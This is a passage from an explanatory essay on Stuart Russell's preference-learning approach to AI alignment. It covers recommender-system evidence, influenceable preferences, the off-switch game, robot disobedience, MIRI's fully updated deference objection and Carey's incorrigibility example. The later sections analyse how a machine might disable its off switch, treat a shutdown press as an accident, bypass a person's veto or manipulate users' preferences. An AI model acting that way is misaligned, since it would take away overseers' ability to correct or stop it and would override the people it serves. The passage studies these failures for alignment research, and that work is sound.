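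Envy can also be hard to distinguish from a sense of injustice. Suppose Dora gets a pay rise worth 4 to her, and Carl, who does the same job, feels worse by 5. The plain sum is −1 and the filtered sum is 4. Ignoring Carl's reaction seems right if he merely envies her, but wrong if she got the rise because the manager is her uncle. The women at Jayamma's brick kiln would have had good reason to resent the men's higher pay, but a filter that removed every negative feeling about another person's gain would have discarded their complaint.

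### A moral judgement, and what it misses

Victor's behaviour shows that he enjoys Nell's losses, and the filter makes the machine disregard this. The filter rests on a moral judgement, not on anything Victor does. Kim and colleagues could fairly call it a concession, since Russell has added the kind of ethical test that their own hybrid machine applies before anyone compares benefits. The concession does not refute Russell, because his first principle was already a moral premise, but it makes it harder for him to say that designers need not put any of their own values into the machine.

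He might answer that the filter does follow from people's preferences, because most people would want it. But Nell's protection would then depend on what most people want, and a town where most people enjoyed tormenting a few would vote against the filter. It looks more like one of the norms that Tan and colleagues want affected people to agree on, with Nell among those whose agreement matters.

Russell wants to limit more than malice. In his exchange with Gardels, he put the right to life above a religious reason for killing. A believer with such a reason may feel no ill will, and may even think the killing will save the victim's soul. A filter for malice would not stop him, so the right to life needs a separate rule.

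The filter also does nothing about indifference. Suppose Victor saves money worth 3 to him by buying a cheap shirt, and fumes from the shirt factory harm Nell by 2. The gain and loss are the same as in the first example, but Victor does not want Nell to suffer and has never thought about her. There is no malice to filter out, so the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the machine buys the shirt. Victor gains enough to compensate Nell, but the sum doesn't require him to.

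Many tolerated harms are like the one in the shirt example. People who buy caged eggs, for instance, seldom want hens to suffer. When the victim is a person, the sum at least includes her loss, so the machine would not buy the shirt if Nell lost 4 from the fumes. Indifference is most dangerous to those, like the hens, whose preferences are not in the sum.

### Future people and young children

A machine cannot observe the behaviour of future people, but it could still infer some of what they will want. De Font-Reaulx knew that Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, and people born in 2150 will presumably want clean water. How much their preferences should count is a separate question. If a designer discounts people's preferences by 3% for each year until their birth, the preferences of someone born in a hundred years count for about 5% as much as those of someone born today.

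The machine's choices may also affect how many people there will be. With a fixed population, total and average utility always rank outcomes the same way, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them. When the population can change, the two rankings can differ. A future with 10 billion people at a utility of 6 each has a higher average than one with 20 billion at 4 each, but a lower total, 60 billion against 80 billion. Harsanyi's observer, who ranks by averages, would prefer the first future, while a machine that maximises a plain sum would choose the second.

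Young children don't yet have preferences about most of what matters to them. A toddler's screams during a measles vaccination are good evidence that she dislikes injections, but they reveal little about whether she would rather have measles. The machine could try to predict what she will want as an adult, which works for the vaccination. It works less well for her upbringing, because her upbringing will shape what she wants. She might grow up to be glad of a childhood spent on music, or of one spent on a farm. Parents' choices are useful evidence, but a machine that always deferred to parents would neglect the children whose parents neglect them.

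### Animals

Animals show what they want by how they behave, and a machine could use inverse reinforcement learning to learn a good deal about what hens prefer. Russell's first principle leaves those preferences out because it counts only human ones.

According to Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Russell says in *Human Compatible* that people's preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that a machine that looks further ahead than people do might act on that concern well enough. Russell also thinks it would be hard to justify building a machine that cared more about animals than people do.

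Moret answers with an analogy to a machine that served only men's preferences, even the ones they would have after long and careful thought. Women would count only as far as men cared about them. The men might be generous, but few people would accept the risk if they could have a machine that counted everyone's preferences. Moret thinks animals would be at greater risk than the women, because people tend to care most about those like themselves and because they have already accepted enormous suffering in factory farms for the sake of taste. The argument mainly addresses a different proposal, in which a machine would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but Moret says similar arguments apply to many other proposals. Moret also accepts that other considerations could outweigh this one in practice.

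The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that equal suffering matters equally whatever the species. In an article for *Noema Magazine*, Singer and Tse estimate that factory farms raise and kill more than 70 billion birds and mammals and nearly 100 billion fish a year. AI systems on these farms can detect disease early. Because disease limits how many animals a farmer can keep together, early detection can also lead to more crowding, and some AI companies advertise that their systems let farmers fit in more animals. Singer and Tse compare this with antibiotics, which farmers first used to treat and prevent disease and which then made crowding possible. More efficient farms also sell cheaper meat, so people buy more of it.

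A machine that served only human preferences could well help people harm animals. Suppose crowding the hens on one farm makes eggs cheaper, which is worth 2 to each of 1,000 shoppers, while 100 other people hate the practice enough to lose 5 each. The sum is 2,000 − 500 = 1,500, so the machine crowds the hens. But suppose there are 10,000 hens and each loses 10. Even if a hen's loss counts only a fiftieth as much as a person's, including the hens subtracts 2,000, and the sum falls to −500. The machine's decision therefore depends on whether the designer gives the hens any weight of their own. That choice matters more under Ng's rule, which would also ignore people who care about the hens but don't feel worse because of how they are treated.

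Singer and Tse point out that animals cannot take part in designing AI or tell anyone that a system is harming them. Animals also cannot object by switching a machine off. With colleagues, Singer and Tse argue in *AI Alignment* (2025) that AI systems should have at least a basic level of concern for animals and should prevent harm to them when doing so has no significant drawbacks. In a 2026 reply to critics, which PhilPeople summarises, they say they chose a "basic" level for practical reasons, not because they think animals deserve no more.

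Russell's machine might often meet that basic standard. Singer and Tse describe companies that use AI to find combinations of plants that taste like animal products. If a machine found a substitute that shoppers liked as much as eggs and could buy at the same price, shoppers would gain nothing from crowding the hens, and the preferences of the 100 people who hate the crowding would be enough to make Russell's machine choose the substitute. If those 100 people stopped caring, Russell's machine would have no reason to prefer the substitute, but a machine that also counted the 10,000 hens still would.

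## What recommender systems show about behaviour as evidence

The calculations about hens, shoppers and spectators assume that the machine already knows what each of them wants. Social media platforms, which billions of people use, instead guess what users want to see from their behaviour. They rank posts mostly by engagement, meaning how likely each user is to click on a post, reply to it, share it or spend time on it. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. If behaviour were reliable evidence of what people want, people should be glad to have a feed that they engage with more.

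### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses an example to explain why people's behaviour might not show what they want. A guest at a party absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

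In their model, two selves share one person. When a post appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes on to the next post without thinking. When it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how the impulsive self will behave. The model uses four numbers:

- v, the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
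- W, the value of whatever the person could have done instead in the time one post takes.
- q, the probability after each post that the reflective self is still interested.
- p, the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the person scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of these wastes time worth W. This gives

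expected posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and a platform tries two changes to its feed.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
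| More moreish | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes raise the number of posts from 5 to 9, so a platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell them apart, even though one nearly doubles the benefit and the other removes most of it. If the platform raises p further, to 5/6, people read 10 posts per visit and gain nothing, and beyond that point they stop coming. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, as it does when a heavy user suddenly deletes their account.

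Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping posts may also be better ones. Suppose v rises with p as v = 2 + 0.8p. At p = 0.5 the benefit is 6, more than the original 5. It then falls to zero just below p = 0.9. The benefit therefore rises with engagement over part of the range and falls over the rest.

The platform in this model tries to maximise its users' benefit but can observe only their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser add-on designed to help users would face the same problem. The result therefore matters for Stuart Russell's programme too, since giving a machine a better objective does not give it the missing evidence. A machine that allowed for both selves could at least remain uncertain about what a long visit meant. It could also give more weight to whether someone opens the app, because the reflective self makes that decision.

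Even then, somebody has to decide which self's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues choose the reflective self. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behaviour. The choice seems right for someone who regrets eating too many crisps, but less obviously right for someone whose reflective self disapproves of all enjoyment.

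### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

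The table gives the differences between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological feeds varied from user to user.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Tweets attacking political opponents | +0.24 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
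| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement feed, so engagement is some evidence of what they want. For political tweets, however, the preference was reversed. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so an observer who judged by time alone would have concluded that this feed suited them better.

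Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted from the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from that side.

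Milli and colleagues mostly fixed this with a small change. When a user had rated several tweets equally, they chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. The new feed had much less hostility towards the other side and did not increase exposure to the user's own side. Its tweets were also rated just as highly, because the change only affected the choice between tweets the user had rated the same.

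Nobody used either simulated feed, and about half of the tweets available for them came from the engagement ranking. With more to choose from, people might have picked polite posts by their opponents. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers some support for this. Young adults arranged their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did. Yet their feeds contained about as much from the other political side, and they said they wanted to see diverse views.

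Asking people at more length may help further. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports an experiment that built feeds from interviews with users: 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. A structured manual method did hardly better than the baseline, with 33% preferring its feed and 28% the baseline. The interview result is encouraging for Russell, who counts speech as behaviour. Still, 29% preferred the baseline to a feed made from their own account of what they wanted, so what people say is imperfect evidence too.

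### Likes, reposts and angry replies

Some actions reveal much more than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. It used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and compared these with the values the users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings of values matched perfectly, and −1 that they were exactly opposite.

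Posts from the accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with those people's values, while the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with them.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they object to it. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but X is known to have given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it, and then argue with those. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop causally, and their data on people's own engagement come from only 149 users.

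If they are right, much of the fault lies in how X's ranking uses replies. An angry reply misleads the ranking, but a machine that inferred preferences could take into account why the person replied and treat the reply as evidence that they disliked the post.

### Do feeds make people more predictable?

Feeds also influence the behaviour they learn from. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that a system built to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become more predictable. He thinks this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism in many countries.

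A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose Ana clicks on 30% of the posts in her feed. If the system showed her 100 angry posts in a row, she would click on only 10% of them, but afterwards she would click on 60% of angry posts. The system would lose 20 clicks during the run. If it then kept showing her angry posts, it would gain an extra 0.3 clicks per post, make up the loss within 67 posts, and come out ahead after that. A system that found this strategy by trial and error would need no concept of anger or of Ana's opinions, but it would have to plan more than 100 posts ahead. A system that always chose the post with the best chance of an immediate click would never start the run, though it might still change her by accident.

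Early support came from simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). When recommenders learned from behaviour they had already influenced, simulated users became more alike without a matching gain in utility. Real users are harder to study. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), when a system's predictions improve, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed by themselves, or the system has led them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

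The best field evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also led them to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

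Turning the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept following the same accounts, and their opinions did not measurably change. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why an earlier study found no political effects from replacing Facebook's and Instagram's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. It also complicates Milli and colleagues' comparison, as they acknowledge, because a chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm's past recommendations.

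Other results fit Russell's claim less well. In the same experiment on X, the algorithm had no detectable effect on people's party loyalties, hostility towards the other party or well-being. Earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence that their algorithms confine people to content they already agree with.

Deliberately changing a ranking can shift hostility a little. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied how many hostile partisan posts 1,256 X users saw over ten days, and found that seeing more made people sadder and angrier straight away. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension for six months around the 2024 US election to give 9,386 people either the usual rankings on Facebook, Reddit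 and X or one of five alternatives meant to reduce division or add reliable news. The alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. X's own ranking evidently did not maximise the time users spent there, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it controls them. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. Designers who replace people's preferences with a worthy goal may therefore make the feed less pleasant to use.

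There is good evidence that a ranking can change the behaviour it later learns from, but none of these experiments measured whether people became easier to predict. The argument that these changes make people more predictable is still mostly theoretical.

### Earlier and later preferences

A machine that served preferences could have a similar incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, examines what happens when a person's reward function can change and the machine can influence it. The reward function is R_θ, where θ now stands for the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each action by the machine can change θ as well as the outside world.

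In one of their examples, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the idea, so showing him one is worth −100. But doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one is worth 100 to him. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0. A machine that adds up how Bob values each step at the time,

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps by showing him conspiracy theories, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Over ten steps it scores 800. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, with clicks as the measure of value.

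The original Bob would want the machine never to show him such things, even if he became a believer, while the later Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. So no policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find a drawback in each.

| What the machine does | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Judges each step by what Bob wants at that moment | It gains by converting him |
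| Judges everything by what he wants at the end | It gains by converting him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Judges everything by what he wanted at the start | It can hold him to old preferences after he has good reason to change |
| Judges by what he would have come to want without the machine | It cannot aim for better preferences than he would have reached alone |
| Serves his current wants but may not alter how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
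| Looks only at the next step | It is less capable and can still choose harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| Judges by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set that is |
| Acts only if every possible Bob would be at least as well off as without it | It may be able to do almost nothing |

A machine that served only Bob's original preferences would have no incentive to make him easier to please. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would persuade him again if he began to doubt. Serving someone's original preferences can also lead a machine to change them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

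The last rule in the table is close to Russell's standard that people should be no worse off with the machine than without it, but it applies that standard to every state of mind a person could reach. It allows a machine to change people when all their possible selves would accept the result. In Bob's case, though, the machine can only leave him alone, because the original Bob objects to anything else.

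Most readers will feel that this is the right answer and that the later Bob's opinion shouldn't count, but this doesn't follow from the numbers. Suppose the machine could instead persuade Bob to take piano lessons, which he dreads but would come to love. The rewards would still be −100 and 100, yet many people would want the machine to persuade him. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Telling education from manipulation therefore takes a judgement that is not in the reward functions. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

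### How far the feeds count against Russell

Critics can fairly cite social media feeds as a warning about inferring what people want from their behaviour. The platforms had huge amounts of behavioural data, yet Twitter's ranking still selected political posts that its users said they wanted less. More data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the ranking successfully predicted what people would do.

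Russell's defenders reply that these systems were never designed to find out what people want. A ranking system that maximises clicks follows the standard model, with no uncertainty about whether clicks are what matters, and Russell uses it as an example of how that model fails. Platforms make some use of surveys and "show less" buttons, but their rankings still depend mainly on engagement.

This is a good reply to the evidence about political tweets and angry replies. In both cases people had other ways to show what they wanted, and a machine that treated clicks as uncertain evidence could have used them. But some of the findings would also be a problem for Russell's machine.

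If people sincerely want fewer posts from their opponents, a machine that inferred this correctly would have a reason to remove those posts. Russell's filter for ill will might not prevent this, since a reader can enjoy agreement without wishing anyone harm. The machine would also count the preferences of other people, who may suffer from living in a divided country. But each reader's feed adds very little to that harm, just as each car added little to the fumes in the town.

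The evidence about whom people follow is more troubling. Following an account is fairly deliberate, and Epstein and colleagues found that posts from followed accounts match people's values well. But Gauthier and colleagues showed that an algorithm can change whom people follow, and that the change outlasts the algorithm. A machine that later treated those choices as independent evidence of what people wanted would be learning partly from the earlier algorithm's influence. To correct for this, it would need to estimate whom people would otherwise have followed, which nobody observed.

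Making the machine uncertain about what Bob wants does not settle his case either. If it asks before showing him his first conspiracy theory, he will say no, and a machine that respects his answer won't show it to him. But if a friend has already converted him, he will sincerely say yes every time. The machine can then follow his current wishes and reinforce the belief, or follow his earlier wishes and overrule an adult about what he may read.

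## What the proofs show, and whether deference lasts

Bob's machine at least asks him before it shows him anything. Two theorems support Stuart Russell's expectation that a machine uncertain about what people want will ask first and accept a refusal. One is about whether people gain from having such a machine, and the other is about whether it will let them switch it off.

### A guarantee about the average person

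*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states the first theorem, which is that a machine that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people, under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of the machine's prior. Solving the game means following the policy with the highest expected reward.

Such a result follows because doing nothing is one of the policies open to the machine, so the best policy must score at least as well on average. If an idle machine leaves people exactly as they would have been without it, they can expect to be no worse off with the machine.

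The support of a prior is the set of reward functions that it gives a probability above zero, and the person's true reward function has to be in that set. A prior is biased if its probabilities are wrong for the people the machine will interact with.

The guarantee covers the average owner, as the example of the machine and the pear tree shows. If the machine has no way of asking the owner, it fells the tree. The theorem holds, but one owner in five loses a tree she loves. Now suppose 40% of owners love their trees and the machine still assumes 20%. It still fells them, and with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30 as before, the true average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. On average, these owners would have done better without the machine.

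Doing nothing also has to be safe. A machine driving a car on a motorway has no safe way to do nothing, because letting go of the wheel would endanger its passengers.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the second theorem. It starts from the worry that a machine with a fixed objective will disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

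Their game has two players, a person and a machine, and a single plan. The machine moves first, and can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. To the person, the plan is worth U and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

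A rational person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and the machine can expect

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the machine can expect to do without the person's help, by acting if U is positive on average and switching off otherwise. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of U and 0.

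Suppose a machine that helps Nadia run her bakery plans to replace the tables with a second oven. There is a 70% chance that she would welcome the extra income, making the plan worth 50 to her, and a 30% chance that she keeps the shop going mainly for the regulars who sit at the tables, making it worth −100.

| What the machine does | She wants the income (70%) | She wants the regulars (30%) | Expected value |
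|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the oven at once | 50 | −100 | 5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for Nadia's decision | 50 | 0 | 35 |

Waiting is worth 30 more than acting in expectation, because Nadia's veto prevents an expected harm of 30 (0.3 × 100). In his slides, Russell puts two theorems under a diagram of this game. One is about the robot's incentive to let people switch it off, and the other is "robot is provably beneficial". Both hold in this example, since the machine gains by waiting and Nadia can expect to gain 35 from having it.

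This protection holds even if the 70% is inaccurate. If Nadia is perfectly rational, a machine that put the figure at 95% would still do better by waiting for her answer, and she would still veto the oven if she wanted the tables. Only a machine that was completely certain would have nothing to gain by waiting.

The machine waits because Nadia's decision depends on what the plan is worth to her. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of the plan's worth, waiting would yield half of 5, or 2.5, and the machine would do better to act at once. It therefore has a reason to protect its switch from lightning but not from Nadia. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with 2015 work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried to add a willingness to shut down to a given objective but could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

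### When the person makes mistakes

Nadia may misunderstand the plan or press the wrong button. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, the machine can expect

0.7 × 50 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 100 × e = 35 − 65e

from waiting. This is more than 5 as long as e is below 30/65, or about 46%, so the machine will put up with a great deal of error.

It will tolerate much less error from her once it has learned more about what she wants. Suppose it is 99% sure that she wants the income. Acting at once is then worth 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 100 = 48.5, and waiting is worth 49.5 − 50.5e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 2%. At 99.9% certainty, the limit is about 0.2%.

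A flat error rate is crude, because people seldom approve a disastrous plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used noisy rationality, which makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. With β = 0.05, Nadia allows the oven 92% of the time if it is worth 50 to her and 0.7% of the time if it is worth −100. When the machine is 70% sure the oven is worth 50, waiting for her decision is worth about 32, more than acting, so it waits. When it is 99% sure, waiting is worth about 46, less than the 48.5 from acting, so it installs the oven without waiting. It bypasses her because she sometimes turns down good plans, even though she would almost certainly have stopped a bad one.

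If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(overruling).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. P(overruling) is the probability that the person goes against the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the plan's value. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the decisions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the requirement as a fine balance.

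Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is not competent to correct it.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, a machine was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain so that it would always wait made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had many possible actions to choose from. A machine with no idea what Nadia wants would wait for her approval, but it would not know which plan to propose.

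### Robots that learn to disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a long series of orders instead of a single decision. The person orders an action, the robot infers something about what they want, and then it does whatever it calculates is best for them.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of a person can expect to serve that person at least as well as a robot that always obeys. An obedient robot is limited by the person's judgement, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The best robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best one.

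In the simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. If four in five of a person's orders were right, the robot would eventually ignore the rest. More erratic people eventually gained more from this, though the robot took longer to learn from them.

All this assumes that the robot's list of what people care about is complete. Suppose a robot driver thinks Ana cares only about time and cost. One route is quick and cheap, another is slow and expensive, and a third is halfway between them on both. Ana orders the third because it follows the river. No weighting of time and cost makes that route better than both of the others, so the robot refuses her first order. In the simulations, robots whose lists left out something people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed.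 Robots whose lists included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than the one that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues used this to design a test. A robot that ignores any prior and picks the reward function that best explains the orders should nearly always agree with a person's first order. Their robot obeyed all of the first ten orders and counted how many it would have agreed with if each had been the first. If the count was low, its list of features was probably incomplete, and it kept obeying. This improved results when features were missing and, after the first ten orders, did no harm when none were. A machine can therefore detect some faults in its own model if it obeys every order for a period.

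### Fully updated deference

A robot that has learned the right things should perhaps ignore bad orders. The worry is about a robot that has learned the wrong things and ignores good ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this into an objection to Russell's whole account of deference. Its article on *updated deference* argues roughly as follows:

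1. An uncertain machine lets people switch it off because their decision carries information about what they want.
2. It can also get that information by observing them.
3. Once it has learned all it can, their decision tells it nothing new, so it has no reason to wait for it.
4. A machine that foresees this has a reason to keep people from switching it off now, so that it can learn the rest and act later.

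Suppose Nadia makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. Waiting for her is then worth 35 − 65 × 0.05 = 31.75. The machine could instead disable its switch, spend a month studying her and then decide for itself. If it would be wrong only 0.1% of the time and the delay reduces the value by 1, this plan is worth 35 − 65 × 0.001 − 1, or about 33.9. The machine therefore has a reason to disable the switch while it is still only 70% sure about the oven.

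Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information, and they acknowledged that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then choose.

A designer could try to block step 2 by making the machine believe that it can learn nothing more from watching people. According to MIRI's article, the machine would then average over its remaining uncertainty, like the gardening machine that could not ask, and would in effect have a fixed objective. It is also hard to make people's decisions informative without making the rest of their behaviour informative too.

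Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post describes a hypothetical machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips, but unsure of the colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour. Once they answer "red", it no longer needs them.

Russell answered that a machine could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other possibility zero probability. A machine with a broad prior would go on asking permission and acting cautiously as long as there was more to learn. He pointed out that continuing to run and observe is itself a plan. Unless the machine was sure the plan was harmless, it would have a reason to announce it and let people refuse. If the machine really had learned what people want, they would be better off letting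 it act.

The bakery figures support that last point. When the machine is 99% sure and Nadia errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 48.5 to her and waiting is worth about 47.0. If the machine's 99% confidence is justified, she gains about 1.5 on average when it acts without waiting.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, well before it is certain. He thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write would by then have settled on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that people never needed to switch off, but if the designers had left out a line of the rule, the machine would prevent them from adding it.

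Russell thought that small errors would be tolerable. If the machine's final estimate of people's preferences still gave them 99.9% of the value they could have had, he wrote, that would probably be far better than anything they could achieve by themselves. Small errors are tolerable in this example because he measures them by how much value people lose. A small error in a description of what people need can lose them much more. A list of a thousand needs that leaves out only oxygen is 99.9% complete, but people would die if they got only what was on it.

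According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. In the bakery example, suppose the machine is 99% sure that Nadia wants the oven, but a sound prior would have left it only 70% sure. Acting is then really worth 5 to her, while waiting would have been worth 31.75. A rule that always made the machine wait would leave her about 1.5 worse off if its confidence was justified and about 27 better off if it wasn't. The machine's designers should therefore prefer the rule if they think there is more than about a 5% chance that the machine is overconfident in this way.

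The machine can't be relied on to reach the same conclusion. If its prior had included the designers' doubts, it would not have been 99% sure. Russell is right that a machine with a good enough prior needs no separate rule about waiting. But people want an off switch mainly in case the prior isn't good enough, and his theorem offers no protection in that case.

### A misplaced plus sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can stop a robot from deferring to people. In its example, a robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function. In the tenth, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot scores the −50 as 54.

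The faulty robot always takes the risky option, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and the person loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, more than the 2 that anyone can gain, so people would be better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth 2 or 54 and stopping is worth 0, so it concludes that nobody would press the switch on purpose and treats a press as an accident. It is still uncertain about the person, but none of the possibilities it considers would make stopping a good idea.

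Carey then tried several repairs. If the designers wire the robot to stop whenever someone presses the switch, people can order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal while avoiding the place where the switch works, it will. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down as well as the faulty ones. Giving it exactly what it would have earned by carrying on works only as long as avoiding the switch reduces its reward. If it had even a slight use for the switch's parts, it would avoid the switch.

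The earlier theorems do not cover these cases, because they assume that the machine's reward function and prior are correct. Carey argues that an off switch exists for occasions when every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, for example on one small module that engineers have verified. His game makes the fault as damaging as it can be, and testing often catches sign errors. But he argues that less extreme faults, such as a wrong prior or a wrong estimate of how much people discount the future, could cause similar trouble.

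### When the two sides know different things

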